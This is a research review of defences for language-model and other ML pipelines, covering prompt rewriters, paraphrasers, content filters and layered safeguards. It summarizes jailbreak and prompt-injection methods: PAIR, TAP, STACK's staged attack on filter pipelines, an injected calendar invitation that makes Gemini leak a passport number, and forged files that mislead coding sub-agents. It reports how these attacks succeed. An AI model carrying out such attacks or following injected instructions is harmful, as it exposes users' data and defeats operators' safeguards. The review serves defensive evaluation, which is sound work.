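A rewriter that preserves the user's intent also preserves harmful intent. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a jailbreak presented a request for a hacking tutorial as part of a film script and specified how the answer should begin. The refiner removed the specified opening but kept the request, adding that the tutorial should be detailed and comprehensive. Huang and colleagues argue that such rewrites make harmful intent easier for the target model to detect, though this helps only if the model then refuses.

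A rewrite may also remove the cues that would have triggered a refusal. Huang and colleagues told their refiner to keep the original intent but avoid words related to any unethical purpose. This could restate a harmful request in milder language, as some jailbreaks do.

Rewriting increased the attack success rate in two of their results. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on 12% of requests without a rewriter and 20% with the refiner. On GPT-3.5, ReNeLLM's rate rose from 60% to 68% with the version of the refiner that had not yet had reinforcement learning, although the final version reduced it to 16%. Each increase is only four of 50 requests, so chance could explain it. The judge also counted only answers with the maximum harmfulness score, which more detailed answers may have reached more often. The DALL·E 3 examples, in which a name disappeared but a public figure still appeared, are clearer,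 though OpenAI did not report how often this happened. To measure the effect directly, a tester could collect harmful requests that the target model refuses, rewrite them, check that the intent is unchanged, and count how many now succeed.

Huang and colleagues combined safety and preservation of meaning in one score. For each attack, the score is zero if the jailbreak succeeds and otherwise equals the similarity between the original and rewritten prompts. The refiner scored 0.72 and the GPT-3.5 paraphraser 0.69, even though the paraphraser had a lower average attack success rate on all four models. The score penalizes a rewriter for removing the harmful request. A rewriter that stops every attack with a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.50, less than the 0.54 for one that lets 40% of attacks through and has a similarity of 0.9 on the rest. Preservation of meaning is better measured on harmless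 prompts, where a change in meaning hurts a legitimate user.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report by the team behind an open image generator, proposes a design rule for rewriters. A good rewriter should be "lower-bounded by the identity transformation", meaning that it should never do worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. It should therefore leave a clear prompt essentially alone and intervene only when something is ambiguous, missing or contradictory. If Q measures how well an output satisfies the original request, the rule is

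Q(f(t(x)); x) ≥ Q(f(x); x) for every prompt x.

This is a sensible rule for harmless prompts and would have prevented the additions to the potato kingdom. But when x is a harmful request, a higher Q gives the attacker more of what they wanted, so a rewriter that followed the rule for every prompt would never make an attack less successful. The Boogu team makes an exception for unsafe prompts, which its rewriter sanitizes, so the rule covers quality and a separate policy covers safety. A corresponding safety rule would be that rewriting must never make the output more harmful. To follow the quality rule for harmless prompts and still stop attacks, the rewriter has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it misses a harmful prompt, it may make the attack more effective, and if it wrongly flags a harmless one, it may change what the user asked for.

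The team's "advantage score" cannot show that rewriting never hurts. Judges compare images made with and without the rewriter, and the score is wins plus ties divided by losses plus ties. With 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, the score is 80/70, or about 1.14, which counts as an advantage even though rewriting made 20 images worse. The score fell below 1 for sexual and other unsafe prompts, which the team attributes to deliberate sanitizing. That could be right, but the score could also fall if the rewriter made images worse without making them safer. Measuring safety requires separately counting unsafe images with and without the rewriter.

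Such a count would apply only to the generator used in the test. *Boogu-Image-0.1* warns that generators learn from differently written captions, so a rewriter that works well with one generator may produce prompts unfamiliar to another and worsen its output. In one example from the paper, adding a single Chinese character for "and" to a prompt about a dragon and a phoenix left the meaning unchanged but produced a markedly different image. A developer who replaces the generator but keeps the rewriter therefore needs to repeat both the safety test and the quality test.

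## Layered defences and adaptive testing, 2025 to 2026

A rewriter can mistake a harmful prompt for a harmless one, so it makes sense to put other layers around it, such as an input filter, safety training in the target model and an output filter. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI protected GPT-5 with layered pipelines, and that other developers had promised similar ones.

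### Do the failure rates multiply?

Developers hope that an attack which gets past one layer will usually run into the next. For two layers, the share of attacks that gets through is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks get through. If both miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10% get through. If the second misses 40% of what the first missed, 4% get through. Fewer than 1% get through if the second catches more than 90% of the attacks the first misses.

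Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) published figures in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that can be used to check this. They tried ten published jailbreak methods on seven models and ran six content filters on both the prompts and the answers. The table uses their results for TAP on the open model Mistral-7B. TAP is a relative of PAIR in which a language model explores several lines of attack at once. Without a filter, it succeeded on 98% of the requests, so nearly every attempt in the table is a working attack. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

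| Filter | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed in both, if independent | Missed in both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 29% | 66% | 19% | 28% |
| LlamaGuard | 13% | 31% | 4% | 8% |
| InjecGuard | 73% | 67% | 49% | 55% |
| o3, used as a filter | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

In every row, more attacks got through than would be expected if the two checks missed attacks independently. With the OpenAI filter, checking the answers caught almost nothing that checking the prompts had missed. Some overlap is expected because the same filter checks both stages, and two filters with different training might overlap less. A few entries elsewhere in the paper's tables contradict each other, so small differences deserve little weight.

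Even a careful measurement of how often two layers miss the same attacks holds only for the attacks tested. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for inputs that get past both, so the layers can fail together even if their failures looked independent on earlier jailbreaks.

### Content filters against old and adapted attacks

Xin and colleagues offer some of the best evidence that layered defences help. On Mistral-7B without a filter, nine of the attacks succeeded on 42% to 99% of requests. LlamaGuard failed to flag 0% to 26% of attempts using the same attacks. The success rate with the filter must be lower than the share it missed, because some unflagged attempts did not produce a harmful answer. Earlier studies that tested models alone therefore overstated how well these attacks would work against a filtered service.

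PromptGuard, one of the six filters, caught almost everything because it flagged everything, including every harmless prompt in the test. This makes the paper's broader claim, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, less impressive. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. LlamaGuard flagged 6% of them and o3 flagged 14%. o3 also took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, which may be acceptable for auditing but is slow for a chat service.

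None of these attacks took the filters into account. In a small additional test, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it counted an attempt as successful only if the answer also passed the OpenAI filter. The attacker needed to see the filter's verdicts but didn't need access to its parameters. The success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without it.

They conclude that filters make attacks meaningfully harder. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4, but one or two more rounds would make little difference to an automated attacker. The filter did reliably protect against people who reuse published jailbreaks unchanged. This is useful, since there may be many such people, but it doesn't show that the filter is robust.

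### A paraphraser in front of Gemini

An AI agent that reads email and calendars receives the attacker's text in the content it retrieves, so a paraphraser has to process that content instead of the user's message. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of this arrangement and seven other defences. In the main test, the user asked Gemini 2.0 to summarize a calendar invitation. The attacker had written the invitation to get the model to copy the user's passport number, mentioned earlier in the conversation, into the event's description.

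The attacker did not know the passport number or the conversation, so a single injection had to work across many conversations. The researchers generated injections with three methods. TAP and Actor Critic both write in ordinary prose, but TAP needs only the model's outputs, while Actor Critic uses the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens. The researchers optimized the injections without the paraphraser for the static test and with it for the adaptive test. The table gives the success rate of each method's best injection on conversations that the optimizer had not used.

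| Attack | No defence | Paraphraser, static attack | Paraphraser, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100.0% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |

The paraphraser did best against Beam Search's random tokens, as the first paraphrasing tests in 2023 would suggest, and worst against TAP, whose injections are plain-language instructions. The best adaptive TAP injection took 1,080 queries to find. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against the undefended model costs less than $10, so almost anyone could afford an attack on this scale.

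The other two methods did worse when adapted to the paraphraser. Shi and colleagues suspect an effect like the gradient obfuscation found in image defences. A real attacker could still replay the static injections, so the fair estimate for each method is the higher of its two results, which is 53.0% for Actor Critic and 17.6% for Beam Search. Reporting only the adaptive figures would have made the paraphraser look better than it was. Across all eight defences and three methods, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 cases.

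Paraphrasing had looked much more effective in an earlier static test on Gemini 1.5, which used email instead of calendar invitations. It cut the success rates of Actor Critic and Beam Search from at least 84% to at most 1% on both Flash and Pro. The accompanying text describes the success rate as close to zero for all attacks, but TAP still succeeded 40% of the time on Flash and 36.4% on Pro. Shi and colleagues observe that results on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on 2.0 and call for a new evaluation of every model version.

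### What the paraphraser costs

Paraphrasing did not reduce the quality of Gemini 1.5's answers in the tests. An automatic grader scored 10,000 summaries of ordinary spam emails, and the average on Flash rose from 0.287 without the paraphraser to 0.305 with it, a small change compared with the spread of the scores. But summarising spam is an easy test, because a summary can still be adequate when the paraphraser drops a date or a condition that would matter if the user had asked the agent to act on the email. Shi and colleagues expected a substantial loss of quality on complicated or detailed text and warned that their data might not capture it.

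Paraphrasing also requires the service to run a second language model before the target model. A classifier can check an email while the target model writes its answer, and the service can discard the answer if the classifier flags the email. But the target model cannot start on a paraphrased email until the paraphrase is finished, so the user always waits for both models. A smaller paraphraser would be faster and cheaper but more likely to lose details.

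The paraphraser and the target model may also disagree about what is acceptable. A paraphraser that refuses to restate an attack acts as an extra filter, as ChatGPT did in the 2023 tests. But if its safety training is stricter than the target's, it will also refuse text that the target would have handled properly. For example, a doctor who asks for a summary of an email about drug overdoses could receive a summary of the paraphraser's refusal. The operator can avoid this by choosing a more permissive paraphraser, but then loses the extra filtering.

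That filtering probably helps less against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. A request to put a number in a calendar entry is not harmful in itself, so safety training that targets violence or hate speech gives a model no reason to refuse it.

### Layers that do not depend on the attacker's wording

Two other defences held up much better than the paraphraser in the same adaptive tests. One was a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to expose private information. It kept the success rates of all three attacks at or below 10.8%. The other was a classifier that compared the user's request with the action the model was about to take, which kept success rates at or below 3.0%. The classifier did not read the retrieved text, so an attacker could influence it only through the model's response.

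The warning would obstruct a user who wants the agent to send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also caution that both defences may be overfitted to simple attacks with a single extra action.

The researchers also tested the warning on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on examples of successful injections and the correct responses to them. Without the warning, TAP still succeeded against this model 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. The warning alone limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and the warning and the trained model together limited it to 6.2%. If the two layers had acted independently, the expected rate would have been about 10% (94.6% of 10.8%), so the combination did somewhat better than expected. However, the newer model may simply follow the warning more reliably, and the researchers do not state whether they optimized the attack again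 for the combination.

Results for the trained model also show how misleading a static test can be. On 1,799 prompts containing injections made for Gemini 2.0, the injection success rate was 92% on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Gemini 2.5's robustness.

### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, extended this kind of test to twelve published defences. Three add protective text to the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), three train the model on attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign), four are filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor), and two rely on information hidden from the attacker (Data Sentinel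 and MELON). None of them rewrites input, so the results apply to the layers that would surround a rewriter.

The researchers deliberately included resource-intensive attacks. Their main automated method used a language model to propose injections and improve them using feedback, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Against filters, the feedback included the filter's confidence score, which a deployed service may not reveal. A second method trained the attacking model itself, through 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, after giving it the original paper's description of the defence. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

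Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% on the AgentDojo benchmark, but the search attack reached 96%. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attack bypassed it in every case. The attack success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Against MELON, it was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Among the filters, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%.

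The next table compares MetaSecAlign with the open model Llama 3.3 70B behind the same external defences. This tests layering directly, because MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard template.

| External defence | Llama, static | MetaSecAlign, static | Llama, search | MetaSecAlign, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
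| None | 35% | 5% | 100% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 4% | 99% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 31% | 6% | 94% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 4% | 82% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 0% | 61% | 64% |
| MELON | 23% | 0% | 95% | 84% |

Under the static attack, the extra training looks like a strong second layer, blocking most of the attacks that PromptGuard, Protect AI and Model Armor let through and all of those that MELON lets through. Under the search attack, it makes almost no difference except with MELON. Each figure comes from at most 80 scenarios, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of attack is far too large for that. On GPT-5 Mini, the static template never worked, even with no external defence, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. If a developer added a filter to that model and measured a 0% success rate with the static template, the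 result would not show whether the filter works.

PIGuard had a better result, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the target model.

The human participants together succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people made separate attempts while the search ran once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

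How much these results matter to an operator depends on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* explicitly sets aside how hard a defence is to break and considers only whether an attacker with ample resources can break it. It argues that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs offers no real security. But the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, so the attacker's resources make little difference for many of these systems.

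The study left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted content. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. These designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read such content before it can decide what to do. For those tasks, they protect the agent without relying on a model to recognize an attack, unlike every layer in the table.

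### An attack designed for pipelines

McKenzie and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to defeat the layers one after another. Their pipeline used one open model, Qwen3-14B, to answer requests and another, Gemma 2, to classify both the requests and the answers. They set the filters to reject 15% of harmless queries, which few real services would tolerate, so the test favoured the defender. Their main dataset, ClearHarm, contains requests with no plausible legitimate use.

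Three existing attacks had a 0% success rate on this dataset, even though the strongest, which restates requests persuasively, was given 40 attempts per request. STACK, short for "staged attack", develops a way past each component in turn and combines the results into one request. It succeeded on 71% of the requests, also with 40 attempts each.

That result assumes that the attacker can tell which component blocked a request. The attacker needs no access to any component's parameters, but finding the attack took 507 hours of computation on H100 data-centre chips. The 71% figure comes from the best of four finished attacks. An attacker could also run several attacks and keep the best, but a typical run would achieve less.

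In the second test, the researchers developed the attack on a substitute pipeline that they fully controlled and then used it on the original, where it succeeded 33% of the time. This took only 15 hours of computation. The researchers had some access to the target, although people often describe the attack as having none. To save time, they chose the most promising candidates by trying them on the target's individual components. They argue that an attacker could choose by testing whole requests instead, which is plausible but would take more queries. They expected this version to fail against a filter that reads the answer as the model writes it, because the attack relied on the filter receiving the complete answer.

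The layers still helped. Even the best version of STACK succeeded less often than the persuasive attack did on the unfiltered model, because the material that defeated the filters made the model's answers worse. A rewriter in the same pipeline might have disrupted that material, but nobody tested this. Kim and colleagues had already got a paraphraser to copy adversarial text in plain language.

McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. Their recommendations aim to deny the attacker the information that makes this possible:

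- Refusals should look alike whether a filter or the target model blocked the request. One way is to have the target model write the refusal even when a filter made the decision. The interface to Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had acted, and attackers could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries.
- Every request should go through all the stages even after an early one has flagged it, so that the response time does not reveal where the request stopped.
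- Developers should tightly control access to their filters and avoid releasing them, or close relatives of them, as open models or public moderation services. Attackers can use those to prepare an attack that transfers.
- The filters should differ meaningfully from any model an attacker could use as a substitute, for example because the developer trained them on private data or started from an unreleased model.

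They also call for better filters, using larger models, more varied training data or several classifiers together. Running every stage uses computation on requests the system has already decided to reject, and a uniform refusal does not tell a legitimate user what to change. These drawbacks get little attention in the recommendations. All four measures delay attackers through secrecy, much as a private paraphraser does. The same reasoning applies to rewriters whose output users can see, such as Azure's for DALL·E 3.

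### A rewriter that learns during the attack

Attacks such as PAIR and TAP use each refusal to improve their next attempt, while the defence stays the same. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) proposed a rewriter that also learns from these refusals. They first trained a small language model to recover the plain harmful request from a jailbreak, then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that led the target model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. In deployment, the rewriter treats any input the target model refuses as harmful, and it updates after every five inputs to make refusal of similar inputs more likely.

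An attacker who sends a long series of nearly identical prompts could push these updates too far in one direction. The rewriter therefore splits each update g into a part that repeats the direction of recent updates and a part that is new, and shrinks the first:

g′ = λ × g(repeated) + g(new), with λ = 0.01.

If recent updates all changed one parameter, and the next update would change that parameter by 3 and a second parameter by 1, the rewriter changes the first by only 0.03 and the second by the full 1. It also keeps training on stored harmful and harmless prompts to preserve the effects of its earlier training.

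Kaneko and colleagues measured how harmful GPT-4o mini's answers were under AutoDAN, an attack that evolves jailbreaks by combining and altering earlier ones. The score from the safety classifier Llama Guard was 0.67 without a defence, 0.63 with ordinary paraphrasing and 0.56 with SmoothLLM. The trained rewriter reduced it to 0.40 without learning during use and to 0.23 with it. They left AutoDAN out of the rewriter's training for this test, so the improvement did not come from memorizing that attack. They also report that GPT-4o mini answered harmless questions better with the rewriter than alone.

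The rewriter benefits from learning only if the attacker's failed attempts pass through the defended service. Someone who develops an attack on a substitute, as in the second STACK test, may send a nearly finished prompt, which gives the rewriter little to learn from. Treating every refused input as harmful is also risky, because if the target model wrongly refuses a medical question, the rewriter will learn to produce more such refusals. The stored harmless prompts should limit this, but an attacker might try to cause it by deliberately provoking refusals of innocent requests.

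A rewriter of this kind is also harder to test, because the pipeline's response to a prompt depends on what other people sent earlier. A success rate therefore describes the rewriter only at one point in its history. Kaneko and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless prompts in random order and averaged four runs, which suits ordinary traffic, but an attacker can choose the order.

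## End-to-end tests in 2026

In 2026 several research groups tested complete pipelines, and some also tested one component alone for comparison. Depending on the system, the component test made the pipeline look much safer or much more fragile than it was.

### Reworded claims against fact-checkers

A fact-checking pipeline takes a claim, searches for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* tested four such pipelines against attacks that reword claims without changing their meaning. Verifact and ICL are research systems that search Google and give the results to a language model. Perplexity is a commercial service whose model searches the web in real time. ClaimBuster is an older system that finds evidence by matching keywords.

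The attacker reworded claims to get false ones labeled true and true ones labeled false. It saw only the true-or-false verdict and had 10 queries per claim. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and a second copy of it analyzed the failures and revised the first copy's instructions. A rewording counted only if it read naturally, scored high enough on two similarity measures, and still made the same assertion according to GPT-4o. The test set contained 500 political statements, about 85% of them false.

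| Pipeline | Accuracy before the attack | Evasion, full attack | Evasion, instructions never revised | Evasion, best word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 82.4% | 40.34% | 35.92% | 2.18% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 30.35% | 20.11% | 3.90% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 19.95% | 14.55% | 1.16% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 97.02% | 95.02% | 26.56% |

The evasion rates appear to be shares of the claims that a pipeline had judged correctly before the attack (86 of 431 for Perplexity), although the paper calculates its confidence intervals as if the rates were shares of all 500 claims. If so, accuracy under attack was about 69% for Perplexity, 50% for ICL and 49% for Verifact, which makes ICL and Verifact almost equally accurate even though their evasion rates differ by ten percentage points.

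The researchers acknowledge that the last column does not support a fair comparison. Word-level attacks replace individual words or characters, and the four in this study need the model's probabilities to choose which ones. The pipelines don't expose probabilities, so the researchers ran these attacks on a surrogate RoBERTa text classifier they had trained on similar claims. That classifier doesn't search for evidence, and a synonym that changes its answer may have no effect on a Google search. The figures are low mostly because attacks on a lone classifier transfer poorly to a pipeline.

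The researchers attribute most of the gap to rewording whole sentences, because the attack did well even when nobody revised its instructions. But that version could query the real pipeline up to ten times. A better control would be a word-level attack that needs only the pipeline's verdicts. The paper's literature review lists several, though ten queries may be too few for them.

The attacker could not see which stage failed, so the researchers looked for patterns in the successful rewordings. These contained more hedging words such as "might" and "reportedly", were 28–54% longer than the originals, had a different sentence structure, and read at college level instead of roughly eighth-grade level. The researchers think the hedging, length and new structure disrupted the search for evidence, while the complex wording disrupted the comparison of claim and evidence. They inferred this from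 the type of change and which pipelines failed, but did not test each change separately.

Hedging may also have worked simply because it changed the claim's meaning. "The law might raise taxes" can be true when "the law raises taxes" is false, so a changed verdict could be correct. The GPT-4o check should have rejected such cases, but no people reviewed the successful rewordings, so the evasion rates may include some.

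According to the paper, evasion was lower in pipelines that searched the web in real time, tied the search closely to the model's reasoning, and were more accurate to begin with. Four systems are too few to separate the effects of these properties, and accuracy does not fit the pattern well, since Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool. ClaimBuster's 97.02% also depends on how the researchers scored it. Its keyword search often found nothing for a reworded claim, and they counted "not enough info" as a wrong verdict, though it does less harm than endorsing a false claim.

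As a defence, the researchers had GPT-4o restate every claim in plain language and remove ambiguous qualifiers before the claim reached each pipeline. Evasion fell from 30.35% to 10.57% on ICL, a relative cut of 65.18%. It roughly halved on Verifact and Perplexity, to 20.77% and 10.43%, and fell to 58.28% on ClaimBuster. The paper describes no attack that searched for rewordings with the simplifier in place, so these results are best read as covering only static attacks. It also gives no accuracy figures for ordinary claims after simplification, which could make a true claim false, for example by dropping "some" from "some banks charge for paper statements".

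### Attacks on inputs the model can never receive

A component test can also find attacks that are impossible in practice. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a neural network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A crystal collimator steers stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber, but only at a precise angle. To find it, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record particle losses. The network labels short windows of this recording by whether the crystal is catching the particles. The researchers used attack algorithms to search for the worst plausible sensor noise, not to simulate an attacker.

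Before the network receives a window, software subtracts the average of each monitor's readings, divides by their standard deviation, and adds zeros at the front until the window has 630 entries. If t stands for these steps and δ for the noise, the pipeline computes

f(t(x + δ)),

while a test of the network alone computes f(t(x) + δ). The noise is in the wrong place, and the difference matters because t can produce only certain outputs. Suppose a window has the readings 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so the software turns them into −1, 0 and 1. An attack on the network might change the 1 to 1.1. The three numbers then average about 0.03, but normalized readings always average exactly zero, so no recording could have produced them. An attack might equally alter the added zeros, which sensor noise never touches.

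Fink and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of 296 test windows for which the attack found no noise that changed the label. Using the attack library Foolbox, they obtained 79.4% when the attack accounted for the preprocessing and for realistic noise. A naive attack on the network alone gave 9.5%. When they converted the naive attack's inputs back into signals and ran these through the real pipeline, most no longer changed the label, and robust accuracy rose to 76.7%.

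Part of the gap comes from unrealistic noise rather than preprocessing. Realistic noise moves both monitors largely together, because they respond to the same beam, whereas the naive attack could change every reading independently. A version that kept this unrealistic noise but normalized the readings and left the padding alone gave 66.9%, which suggests that preprocessing was the larger part of the problem. When only normalization or only padding was ignored, the attack library's result differed from the result on the real pipeline by 9 to 23 points.

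Running the attacks through the real pipeline afterwards is not enough to correct the test. With ART, another attack library, an attack that could alter the padding reported a robust accuracy of 71.6%, which rose to 91.9% on the real pipeline. An attack that left the padding alone gave 83.8%, so the first figure understated robustness and the second overstated it. The attack that could alter the padding had apparently relied on changes that had no effect in the real pipeline and missed others that would have worked.

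The researchers also used their accurate model of the pipeline to improve the network. They trained the network further on adversarial examples, which raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% with twice as much noise, without reducing accuracy in the absence of noise. All the robust accuracy figures are upper limits, because an attack can miss harmful noise. Formal verification could in principle prove that no such noise exists, but many verification tools cannot easily handle normalization that depends on each window.

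Testers can misjudge language-model pipelines in the same way. *Can It Reach the Generator?* examined a shopping assistant that retrieves product descriptions, reranks them and recommends three products. Earlier studies had placed the attacker's description directly in the model's context. When the researchers instead edited the description in the product database and ran the full pipeline, retrieval dropped about a fifth of the attacked descriptions that had originally ranked tenth. The standard injected command was the strongest attack at the reranking stage, but only 59.3% of the descriptions containing it got through retrieval because the added text weakened their match with the query. Attacks that optimized tokens with gradients succeeded less than 2% of the time end to end, and the more effective attacks lost 13.8% on average.

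With retrieval held fixed, reranking raised attack success by 16.5% on average, because the injected text also influenced the reranking model. Earlier tests had therefore left out both reranking, which strengthens attacks, and a stage that blocks them.

### Rewriting the reply instead of the request

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) places a defensive rewriter after the target model, whereas the defensive rewriters in earlier tests changed the model's input. It defends against multi-turn jailbreaks in which the attacker uses a judge model to score each reply for progress towards a harmful goal, then writes the next message based on that score. D-Judge rewords the replies to sound more harmful while keeping their meaning. The attacker's judge then scores them too highly, so the attacker stops too early or builds on a message that had not worked.

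Gong and colleagues trained a small language model to reword replies, using pairs of replies that had the same meaning but different scores from Llama Guard. A separate model checks that the original and reworded replies imply each other. If they don't, the small model tries again, up to five times.

Gong and colleagues tested five conversational attacks on GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests. D-Judge reduced the average attack success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%. Paraphrasing the attacker's messages reduced it only to 54.6%, and the best content filter only to 40.4%. Because a defence that raises harmfulness scores would distort an ordinary measurement, they scored the target model's original reply at the point where the attack ended.

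That choice is reasonable, but it leaves out any harm the rewriter adds. Its instructions are to remove warnings and turn cautious statements into direct commands. If an attack has partly succeeded, the attacker may receive a more usable version of the answer. The rewording is supposed to add no information, but human reviewers disagreed with 10% of the rewordings that the automatic check had accepted. A full end-to-end evaluation would also have people assess the replies that users receive.

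The effect on ordinary answers was moderate. The average score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, fell from 8.99 to 8.34. Gong and colleagues note that this drop may exaggerate the loss in quality, since D-Judge is designed to mislead such graders. On IFEval, which checks compliance with precise instructions, the share of prompts answered correctly stayed at 77%. Neither benchmark focuses on sensitive but legitimate questions, such as those about medication, where people may need the warnings that the rewriter removes. D-Judge also takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs an average of 1.5 attempts per reply in normal use, which would add about three seconds to a 400-token reply.

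Gong and colleagues tested D-Judge against attackers who knew about it, using X-Teaming, the attack that had done best against it. Warning the attacker's judge that replies might have been reworded made little difference. X-Teaming succeeded 72.2% of the time without D-Judge and 17.0% with it. Continuing the attack after the judge had given its highest score helped the attacker more, with success rates of 73.0% without D-Judge and 30.8% with it. The choice of judge also mattered. D-Judge reduced the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 was.

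The paper reports no test that combined these measures or in which the attacker trained a judge on D-Judge's rewordings. Image preprocessors also wasted attackers' queries until the attackers learned to account for them, so the 8.6% figure probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. Gong and colleagues expect little protection against prompts that an attacker has already perfected on another model, as in the second STACK test.

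### Why the component tests erred in different directions

| System | Where the intermediary sits | What the attacker observes | Likely error of a component test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | Evidence search, between the claim and the model that judges it | Only the final verdict | Overstates robustness: attacks on a lone classifier rarely transfer |
| Collimator classifier | Normalization and padding, before the network | Everything, because the tester has full access | Understates robustness: many successful inputs cannot occur |
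| GPT-4o with D-Judge | After the target model | Reworded replies | Understates robustness: the attacker gets accurate feedback |

A component test understates robustness when the attacker can do things in the test that the full pipeline prevents. In the collimator test, the attacker could choose impossible inputs, and with D-Judge, the attacker gets an accurate view of the replies. The test can also overstate robustness if it leaves out something a real attacker can do, such as trying a rewording on the actual fact-checker and seeing the verdict.

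Replaying finished jailbreaks would not show D-Judge's effect. D-Judge does not change the attacker's messages or the target model's original replies, and Gong and colleagues score those original replies. The success rate would therefore be the same with or without the defence, apart from random variation.

Researchers still use substitutes for whole pipelines, partly because whole pipelines can be slow to run. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) notes that its full detector can take several seconds to check a single file. The paper considers four attackers, who know the detector's signatures, its static-analysis model, both or neither. Gray-box tests of rewriters could vary the attacker's knowledge in a similar way.

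### When one model writes the prompt for another

In many AI agents, an orchestrator model divides up a task and rewrites the user's request as instructions for other models, called sub-agents, which rewrite what they find into reports for the orchestrator. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents. Prompt injections sent through the channels between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and those that manipulated the orchestrator and spread from there succeeded 28% of the time. Testing one agent in isolation leaves out these routes.

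Dividing up a task can also hide its purpose. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied a system in which GPT-5 wrote subtasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried them out on a computer. An instruction to type a username gives Claude no reason to refuse, even if the whole task is harmful, so only GPT-5 could reliably stop it. The researchers took 80 tasks that had previously led to unsafe outcomes and varied the size of the subtasks from 2 steps to 20. GPT-5 refused more often when it delegated larger subtasks. Testing whether each model refuses the full request would miss this problem, because Claude receives only the subtasks.

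In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on questions about a collection of files. One or more files were forgeries that supported a wrong answer, but the collection still included the genuine record. Each forgery had two visible flaws: it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the strong model and Haiku 4.5 for the weaker sub-agents, while Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, respectively. The table shows how many of 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery.

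| Agent and type of forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model delegating to weaker | Strong model delegating to equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, expert's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

A test of the strong model alone would have found almost no problem. In the test with several forged documents, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line in all 180 cases when it read the files itself. When it delegated the reading to Haiku, Haiku reported the problem in only 96 cases. Opus then gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the other 84. Delegation alone did not cause these errors, since they stayed near zero with an equally strong sub-agent, and delegation caused none when the files contained no forgery.

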